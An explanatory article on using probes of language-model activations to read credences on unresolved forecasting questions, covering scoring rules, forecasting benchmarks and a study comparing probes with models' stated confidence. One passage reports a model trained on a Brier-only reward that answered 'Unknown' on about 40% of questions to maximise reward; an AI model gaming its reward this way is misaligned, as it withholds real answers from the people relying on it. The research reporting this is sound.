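# Probing language models for beliefs about questions not yet resolved

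## Open questions, credences and probes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. To find out what a model has inferred about a question, apart from what it writes, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Most probing research uses questions with known answers. Researchers who probe for beliefs about unresolved questions try to do the same where nobody has the answer yet, and to recover a probability instead of a yes or no.

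In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Machine-learning papers often attribute credences to language models. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists mean these attributions literally, that models plausibly have credences but this has not been proven, and that the usual measuring techniques may not track credences even if models have them. There is little direct evidence on unresolved questions. The main study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (July 2026), centres on an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned for forecasting. For much of the rest, we have to reason from work on settled facts.

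### Kinds of unresolved question

A question counts as unresolved if there is a definite way to settle it but nobody yet knows the answer. Some unresolved questions concern future events, such as whether the Rhine gauge at Kaub, Germany, will fall below 80 centimetres in August 2027. Others concern existing quantities that nobody has measured, such as the share of wells in an untested district whose water exceeds the legal limit for arsenic. Others concern scientific hypotheses awaiting a test. For example, physicists do not know whether the neutrino is its own antiparticle, and they are looking for a rare form of radioactive decay that would show that it is.

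The differences matter mostly for checking a reading. The Rhine question resolves by itself, and anyone can look up the gauge in September 2027. The question about the wells resolves only if somebody samples them. Seeing the decay would settle the neutrino question, but not seeing it would only show that the decay is rarer than the experiment could detect. A usable version of the neutrino question therefore needs a named experiment and a date, which makes it close to a question about a future event.

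Unmeasured quantities are also awkward to study because a researcher needs the true value to score the model. As a stand-in, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) computed 178 statistics from public datasets for *OpenEstimate*. They produced most of these by filtering on randomly drawn conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. Anyone with the dataset can check the number, but it is unlikely that anybody had written it down before. The team built the test this way partly because the outcomes of forecasting questions eventually leak into the training text of later models.

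### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector at one token position after that layer. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward term transforms the vector at its own position. Each layer adds to what is there, so the vector for the word "August" gradually takes on information about the river, the gauge and the water level named before it. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called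 a logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

The vectors along the way are the model's activations, also called hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per position in each layer, so a question of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. A probe needs a smaller input of fixed size, usually the vector at the last token in a single layer. That position can draw on everything before it, and the model uses it to produce the next word. The alternative is to average the vectors over all the tokens. Goel and colleagues tried both at every layer and kept whichever worked best.

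### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe turns one activation vector h into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5; if it is 0.85, p is 0.70; and if it is 3, p is about 0.95. The weights w define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

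Researchers find w and b from labelled examples. To build a truth probe, which separates true statements from false ones, they run a few hundred or a few thousand statements through the model, store the activations, and label each statement y = 1 if it is true and y = 0 if it is false. They then adjust w and b to make the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

as small as possible. A false statement that gets p = 0.9 adds 2.30 to the total, while a true one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. The language model stays frozen throughout. With 4,097 adjustable numbers a probe can easily fit its training examples by accident, so only its score on examples outside the training set means anything.

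The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who applied it to image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In their account, a probe tests only whether information about some factor is present in a given part of the model, which doesn't show that the model uses it. Keeping the probe linear partly guards against the probe itself creating the distinction it detects. Goel and colleagues argue that a more flexible classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary of its own, whereas a linear one succeeds only if the two classes already lie on different sides of a flat surface. Linear probes are not necessarily less accurate. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), they predicted whether a model's answer was correct better than non-linear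 probes did.

### The missing labels

All of this requires a label, y. For the question about the Rhine in August 2027, annotators cannot supply one before the month is over. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) poses the more general problem of how to read out what a model knows in domains where people cannot supply the right answers.

Researchers can train a probe for questions that have no known answer yet in three ways. They can train it on past questions that have since resolved, usually to predict whether the model's own answer turned out right. They can train a truth probe on settled facts and apply it to the open question, hoping that the direction in the activations that separates true from false also separates likely from unlikely. Or they can train without answers, as Burns and colleagues did. This method completes each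 question once with "yes" and once with "no", then searches for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to 1 and are not both 0.5.

Even if every outcome were available, a probe fitted to outcomes might not measure the model's credences, because a label of 0 or 1 records only whether the event happened. Fitting pushes the probe's output p towards the frequency with which statements come true when the activations look a certain way. That frequency might be a better forecast than any the model itself holds, in which case it would be useful but would not be the model's credence.

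### Where to read a credence

Put the Rhine question to a model, and there are three places to look for its credence.

The obvious measure of a model's credence is the probability it states when asked how likely an event is. This is easy to get and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the model generates that number by random sampling, as it does any other text, so asking again may give a different figure. Researchers also differ in whether they ask for the chance of the event or for the model's confidence in its own answer. If a model answers "no" with 80% confidence, it has put the chance of the event at 20%.

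The output margin is measured one step earlier, before the model has chosen a word, and is the score for "yes" as the next word minus the score for "no". Since a vocabulary contains several spellings of each, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) subtracts the highest score among the variants of "No" from the highest among the variants of "Yes". If the model has to pick one of two tokens at the standard temperature, the function from the probe formula converts the margin into a probability, and a margin of 0.85 again corresponds to 0.70. When the model takes the higher-scoring word, margins of 0.1 and 6 both produce "yes", so the written answer doesn't show how large the margin was. Some researchers instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. For one-word answers, as Keeling and Street explain, the share of each answer approaches its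 output probability, so this is a slower way to measure much the same quantity.

The third place to look is the activations themselves. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that the margin is already a linear function of the last layer's activations, with weights that come from the model's own vocabulary matrix. A linear probe has the same form, but the researcher chooses the layer and fits the weights. Computing the margin from the activations, and then the answer from the margin, can lose information but can't add any. A probe therefore has access to at least as much information as the margin contains, but whether it finds more in practice is an empirical question.

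These readings often disagree, at least on questions with known answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on factual and mathematical questions in five models of up to seven billion parameters. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other signals (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation). The readings disagree partly because each depends on how it is taken. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) held the answer fixed and changed only the context in which the token score was read, which moved the gap between stated and token confidence by about the size of the gap itself.

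### Scoring the readings

Suppose a probe gives a reading of 0.7 for whether the Rhine at Kaub will fall below 80 centimetres, and the river does. That outcome shows very little about the probe's accuracy, because 0.7 allows for either result. Evaluation takes many questions, so suppose there is one for each of ten gauges along the river, and the water falls below the mark at seven of them.

Calibration and discrimination are separate virtues. Stated chances are calibrated when they match frequencies, so about 70% of the gauges given a 70% chance of falling below the mark should do so. Discrimination is how well a score ranks the gauges that fall below the mark above those that do not, whatever the score's scale.

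The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, forecasts are sorted into bins, and the absolute differences between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin are averaged, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn gauge that fell below its mark had a higher score than a randomly drawn one that did not, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

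The Brier score responds to both virtues. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, and lower is better. If the true chance of an event is c and the forecast is f, the expected score is

c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = c(1 − c) + (f − c)²

With c = 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and forecasting 0.95 gives 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. Forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25 whatever happens, so the overconfident forecast of 0.95 is worse than 0.5. The squared term is zero only at f = c, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true chance. This property makes the Brier score a "proper scoring rule". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, contrast it with ECE, which a forecaster can push towards zero by quoting the overall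 average every time. The 0.21 that remains at f = c comes from the uncertainty of the event, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

Here is how three forecasters would fare on the ten gauges.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 for every gauge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 for the seven that fell below the mark, 0.85 for the three that did not | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.2185 |
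| Modest | 0.8 for five gauges, of which four fell below; 0.6 for the other five, of which three did | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives every gauge the same probability. The overconfident forecaster ranks the gauges perfectly but is badly calibrated, and it gets the worst Brier score of the three. Anyone who noticed the pattern could bring that score to 0 by reading every forecast above 0.9 as a yes and every forecast below it as a no. The constant forecaster's forecasts can't be repaired this way because they are all the same. This difference matters for probes because one that has learned nothing can get a very good ECE, while one that ranks well on the wrong scale may still be worth having. Sarfati and colleagues treat the Brier score as the more reliable single summary for this reason.

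Real models can behave much like the constant forecaster. Ghosh and colleagues had three signals for 842 questions: the model's stated confidence, agreement among its repeated answers, and a probe. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.037, largely because it stayed near the overall rate of correct answers. Agreement had an ECE of 0.070 but separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and its Brier score was 0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence. The probe had a Brier score of 0.152, although it was trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would agree with each other, not whether they were right. ECE also depends on the number of bins. For the same probe on the same questions, it was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

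## How well language models forecast when they are simply asked

A probe is only useful as a forecaster if it does better than asking the model for a probability. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), gave a model retrieved news articles and fine-tuned it on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than prediction markets. In these markets, people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe the resulting accuracy as comparable to humans'.

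### Results in 2026

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup is a seasonal contest run by Metaculus, an online platform where people and bots submit probabilities for future events.

A separate Metaculus series compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' record.

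| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Most of these bots do much more than ask a model a question. GreeneiBot2, the top bot in the spring, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines the forecasts from multiple runs. The bots that Metaculus itself operates come closer to simply asking. They share a prompt containing the question, a summary of the news and the date. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario each for "no" and "yes", and finally a probability. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status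 quo. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026, for the first time, none of them made the top ten. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in that season's Metaculus Cup, and also 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

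A fair test of a probe compares its forecasts with the probabilities the same model states when given the same news. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so researchers outside the AI companies usually work with open models much smaller than the ones in these tournaments.

### Forecasts and market prices

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The firm, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has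 not found that language models match them in its client work, though it calls the sample small.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price for these. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked how many of 527 forecasters improved on that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, so an entrant that copied it would have done better than most of the field. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them did reliably better than the price, and neither did the superforecasters' median.

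*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that also puts market prices in the prompt. On 1,367 resolved events, many models had small calibration errors, but they were slower than the markets to absorb information as resolution approached. Because the models saw the prices, their good calibration could partly come from the market. Probing has the same problem, since a probe applied after the model has read the price may just recover the price. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) blocks prediction-market sites from its web search. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays resolved market events step by step. Research tools improved the Brier scores of all twelve models it tested, but every model still did worse than the historical market forecasts.

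### Training on resolved news

Developers can also train a model to forecast. Events after a model's training cutoff are still in the future for the model, even if newspapers have already reported them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used such events to build OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 questions. Researchers have since trained probes on these questions as well.

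The team started with 248,321 articles published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, each with some background, rules for settling it, and a short answer copied from the text. The same method, applied to later Guardian articles, produced the question of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A second model removed the 60% of questions that the article did not clearly settle, then kept the best remaining question from each article. Over 40% of the remaining questions gave away the answer in their wording, so the second model rewrote them and the team discarded any that still contained it. Training a model on questions that had not gone through this last step made it worse at forecasting.

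More of the questions are about "who" or "which" than "whether", because a model that reasons badly can still get a yes/no question right about half the time. Training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

In training, the model attempts each question several times. Each time it gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and another model checks the answer. Training makes the attempts that earn more than the group's average more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. The reward is

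R = 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right

R = −q² if the answer is wrong

The leading 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

c + 2cq − q²

As with the ordinary Brier score, stating the true chance pays best, and at q = c the expected reward is c + c².

Each part of the reward mattered. With accuracy alone, the expected reward is c, so training does nothing to keep q accurate. The model's Brier-type score fell below zero, the score it would have got by always writing q = 0. If q were the same on every question, a score below zero would mean that q was more than twice the share of questions the model got right. With the Brier part alone, the highest expected reward is c², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01. The model trained this way answered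 "Unknown" on about 40% of questions, with a stated probability close to zero. With the accuracy term added, the same guess earns 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

Chandak and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, an open model. They added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus because training on open-ended questions alone had not improved its yes/no forecasts. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. Calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting. These results show how much training can improve a small model, but they are weak evidence of how it would compare with today's best models, because the comparison models date from 2025.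 Training also makes the model's stated probability harder for a probe to beat, because that probability has already been fitted to outcomes. A probe should have more room to improve on the forecasts of a model without this training.

### Where stated probabilities go wrong

Accuracy varies a lot by subject. Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5 got 84% right in geopolitics and 52% in sports. Its Brier score was 0.14 in geopolitics and 0.28 in sports, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

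Some of the study's other probability scores are doubtful. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy in geopolitics, 88%, but a Brier score of 0.40. If its yes/no answers agreed with its probabilities, each right answer would add at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the Brier score for 22 right and 3 wrong answers could be at most 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no", which was then scored as the chance of "yes". The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

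Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news snippets with each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 40% to 68% in finance, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 68% to 40% in entertainment. Each change amounts to only seven questions, so the exact sizes mean little, but the models' written reasoning shows how news can mislead them. When asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model without news took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered yes. When given snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered no. News does help on average, and Chandak and colleagues measured accuracy gains of 9 to 18% from retrieved articles.

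Yes/no questions also fail to reveal that more capable models can be worse at forecasting some quantities. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to describe a distribution by giving the values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 steps of growth and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality was −0.62, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. When growth was linear before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

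The more capable models were better at spotting the exponential trend and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so the top was far too high when the trend broke. The same happened with US measles counts from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation between capability and forecast performance was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty. In forecasts of a simulated strategy game, more capable models did worse at long range when Merrill and colleagues scored the whole distribution, but better when they scored yes/no questions. A probe that gives one probability for one threshold could also miss the fault.

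Ignorance doesn't fully explain these errors. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about episodes of hyperinflation, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 trials. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting from Brazilian prices of 1985–1989, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

### The turnout forecast

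FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a similar mismatch on a yes/no question, this time with a forecast that was too low. FutureSearch sells forecasting, and the case comes from its own benchmark, BTF-2. The question, as of October 2025, was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election that November. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries. It multiplied these to get 1.34 million, above the threshold. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than two million people voted.

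The estimate was only about 3% above the threshold, so it did not justify a confident "yes". But doubt about the ratio is a reason to move the forecast towards 50%, and going below 50% requires a reason to think 1.22 was too high. A forecast of 55% would have had a squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the agent's forecast of 25%.

FutureSearch found other cases like this. The agent described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, but gave this only an 8% chance, and the council then adopted one by that route. The agent also made the opposite mistake, giving an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, when it fell by about 5%. Human experts found the turnout case while reviewing 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. A low forecast appears in such a sample only if the event happened, so it will tend to look underconfident.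 These cases therefore can't show how common the fault is.

Anyone could see the problem by reading the agent's reasoning, but a probe could help explain it. If a researcher had probed the activations just after the multiplication, a reading well above 0.5 would suggest that the model had moved towards "yes" and that something later lowered the number. A reading near 0.25 would suggest that the arithmetic had made little difference to the model's estimate. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot run this test on it.

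## Training a probe on past questions that have resolved

Questions that have already resolved provide the labels needed to train a probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on tens of thousands of these questions and compared the probes' readings with the confidence the model stated for the same forecasts. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The team works for Eternis and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting neural networks, so both employers gain if probes work well. Goodfire's AI research platform, Silico, ran the experiments with feedback from the team, who reviewed and edited the designs, code and text.

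### From forecasts to labels

The questions come from OpenForesight, a set of short-answer news questions that Chandak and colleagues generated. One question is which court will hold the first hearing for an Irish rapper facing a terror charge (the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts also include passages from about five news articles. The forecaster reasons in writing, gives one answer, and states the probability that it is right.

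Another language model then labels the forecaster's answer by comparing it with the true one, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. The label depends on both the forecaster's answer and what happened, so the probe is a correctness probe, which predicts whether a model's answer will turn out right.

Sarfati and colleagues used one attempt at each training question for training, and ten attempts at each of OpenForesight's 302 test questions for testing, or 3,020 attempts in all. The test questions resolved later than the training questions and come from different news outlets.

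The forecaster was overconfident. It got about 37% of its attempts right but stated an average confidence of about 50%. Its confidence also did not reflect how much its answers varied. The team raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of attempts that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but average confidence stayed near 50%.

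### Pooling the activations

A probe can use the last token alone, but Sarfati and colleagues tried three ways of pooling activations across a whole span of text. The span could include a prompt of nearly 3,000 tokens and the reasoning after it. For a span of n tokens with activation vectors h₁ to hₙ at one layer, the standard forms are as follows.

**Mean pooling** averages the vectors and applies a linear probe to the result:

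z = w·[(1/n) Σ hₜ] + b

**Attention pooling** replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A learned vector q determines how much each token counts:

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

z = w·[Σ aₜhₜ] + b

**Covariance pooling** first compresses each vector to a short one, uₜ = Phₜ, which had 64 entries in this study. It then records which entries rise and fall together over the text:

C = (1/n) Σ (uₜ − ū)(uₜ − ū)ᵀ

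z = Σᵢⱼ WᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + b

Here ū is the average of the short vectors, and some versions skip the subtraction. Training sets w, b, q, P and W.

Mean pooling gives a filler word the same weight as the name of the likely winner, while attention pooling can learn to give the name more weight. Covariance pooling can pick up combinations of features that neither average shows, but it multiplies activations together, so the probe is no longer linear. This raises the risk that the probe creates the distinction it is supposed to detect.

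The probe converts the score z into a probability p, and training minimises the average cross-entropy loss, using the same formulas as for a linear probe. This loss favours calibration. If a group of attempts look identical to the probe and a share c of them are right, the slope of their average loss with respect to p is (p − c)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = c, where the loss is lowest. This holds only for attempts like those in the training data, so the team set aside a tenth of the training questions and kept the version of each probe that did best on them.

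The team trained 756 probes, covering every type of probe at all 36 layers and at seven reading positions: the end of the prompt, five points from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and the end of the reasoning. The best ones read layers 19 to 24. Attention probes ranked the attempts well but were overconfident, while covariance probes ranked them about as well and were better calibrated.

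The team chose a covariance probe that reads layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They appear to have picked it partly for its scores on the 302 test questions, which would make those scores somewhat too high. Neighbouring layers did about as well, so the effect is probably small.

### The probe against stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training them to forecast. These are the results on the OpenForesight test questions.

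| Model | Probe | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | covariance, layer 21 | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | mean, layer 28 | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | attention, layer 18 | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

On the Eternis forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but did not rank the attempts any better. The forecaster was overconfident mainly when its stated confidence was high. When it stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Below 0.5, it was close to calibrated.

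A lookup table could correct most of this miscalibration. Given enough past forecasts, a researcher can read 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44, which lowers the expected Brier score by 0.053 for forecasts of 0.93 and by 0.096 for forecasts of 0.75. This doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts, but they already rank questions as well as the probe does. Training on a large set of outcomes set the probe's scale, while nobody rescaled the stated forecasts in this comparison. The probe's lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that it contains information missing from the stated forecasts. The two might still contain different information despite their equal AUROCs, in which case combining them would beat either alone.

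The team did rescale stated confidence in a separate experiment on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with a published recipe meant to improve both its reasoning and its calibration, then tested it on 580 attempts at competition problems. They adjusted its stated confidence by isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing step function from stated to observed frequencies. The adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The paper lists the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match these figures, but the probe is worse calibrated either way. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. This evidence comes from settled questions, but the same adjustment would be easy to try on the forecasts.

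The size of the probe's advantage on the forecaster is also uncertain. In the main comparison, which used a temperature of 1.0, the ECE of the forecaster's stated confidence was 0.093. In the temperature experiment, on nearly the same questions, it was 0.118 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.122 at 1.2. The difference is about half the probe's advantage, though a higher ECE for stated confidence would make that advantage larger.

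The probe's calibration got worse on questions from other sources. It was still better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. But its ECE on the Al Jazeera questions was three times its ECE on the original test set. On new unresolved questions, such a probe's ECE is likely to be closer to 0.140 unless the questions closely resemble the training data.

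### Models without forecasting training

The GLM results are harder to explain by rescaling, because both probes had an AUROC about 0.1 higher than the stated confidence, and an adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts leaves AUROC unchanged. The team trained these probes on 11,835 attempts at 3,945 questions and chose them on a separate validation set, which avoids the selection problem with the Eternis forecaster.

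But these probes read the written reasoning up to the final answer, and GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer there, so a probe could pick up the draft. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 423 of 2,960 attempts that had a usable stated confidence and no drafted answer. The probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111), so it could be zero. With GLM-4.5-Air, they removed attempts in which a probability had already appeared in the reasoning, since a probe could pick up that number. On the remaining 1,747 attempts, the advantage was 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149).

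That last result is the study's best evidence that activations can rank forecasts better than the model's stated confidence does. The length of the reasoning did not explain this result, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. However, the study compared activations only with stated confidence, which is often the weakest of a model's outputs.

The GLM models also avoid a problem with the Eternis forecaster, which had trained on the same pool of questions as its probe. A model may be right more often on questions it has trained on, and its activations on them may differ too. If so, the probe would overestimate how often the forecaster is right on new questions. This would worsen the probe's calibration, so the overlap can't easily explain the low ECE, but it does make the result less informative about forecasters in general.

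### What a correctness probe detects

The Eternis forecaster got 86% to 94% of attempts right when the retrieved news passages mentioned the eventual answer, and about 30% right otherwise. Chandak and colleagues retrieved only articles published at least a month before resolution, so the passages usually mentioned the answer as one possibility rather than reporting the outcome. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the news contains a strong candidate.

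As a rough estimate, if accuracy is 90% with the answer in the prompt, 30% without it and 37% overall, about 12% of prompts contain the answer. Those prompts account for about 28% of the right attempts and 2% of the wrong ones. A probe that detected only whether the prompt contains the answer would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.28 − 0.02)/2 = 0.63. The actual probe's AUROC was 0.756, so it must also detect something else. Scoring it only on prompts without the answer would show how much this adds.

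The other likely candidate is difficulty. Anyone who knows the background can answer some OpenForesight questions with near certainty, such as which stadium will host Club Brugge's home match against Rangers, while others have dozens of plausible answers. A probe that separated easy questions from hard ones would predict correctness quite well without detecting anything about the particular answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* leaves open whether its own linear probe encodes "this answer is wrong" or "this problem is hard".

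The Eternis results suggest that the probes largely detect how difficult a question is. Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so these probes scored all ten the same, whatever the answer. Sarfati and colleagues report that ranking improved as the reasoning went on, but the probe they chose, which reads all of the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.756. Most of what it detects therefore seems to be present before the model writes an answer.

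*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that probes could predict several kinds of model behaviour in advance, but not wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It attributes this failure to the need for knowledge from outside the model. Forecasts need such knowledge too, because the model has no access to the outcome. But forecasting questions differ widely in difficulty, and a model may contain information about how hard a question is even when it lacks the answer.

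Simple baselines can help separate these explanations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares its correctness probes with a classifier that uses only the prompt's words and another that uses only its length. If a word-based classifier scored close to 0.76 on OpenForesight, the forecasting probe would be detecting little more than which topics are hard.

### Answers without reasoning

If most of the information is present before the model starts reasoning, the answer may be present then too. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by adding an empty reasoning section to the prompt so that the model had to answer immediately.

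This forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two Al Jazeera sets. Stated confidence also changed little with reasoning (the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.90 on the test questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the right answer after reasoning in 4% of cases and repeated the same wrong answer in 72%.

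The team also extracted the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and measured how spread out they were with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 when eight answers share it equally. The team then divided the questions into three equal groups by H.

| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, after reasoning |
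|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

This measure sorts the questions well by how likely the model is to be right, and it needs no probe or training labels. A correctness probe that reads the prompt should at least beat it. The team also trained a simple classifier on the spread and a few related numbers to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

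### From correctness to the chance of an event

A correctness probe estimates c, the chance that the model's answer is right. For a yes/no question, c converts into a credence the same way stated confidence does. P(yes) is c if the model answers "yes" and 1 − c if it answers "no". If the model answers "no" to the question about the Rhine, a reading of 0.7 means a 0.3 chance that the river falls below 80 centimetres. A reading of 0.4 means a 0.6 chance, which contradicts the model's answer. If a well-calibrated probe often gave readings below 0.5 on yes/no questions, reversing the model's answers to those questions would make it more accurate.

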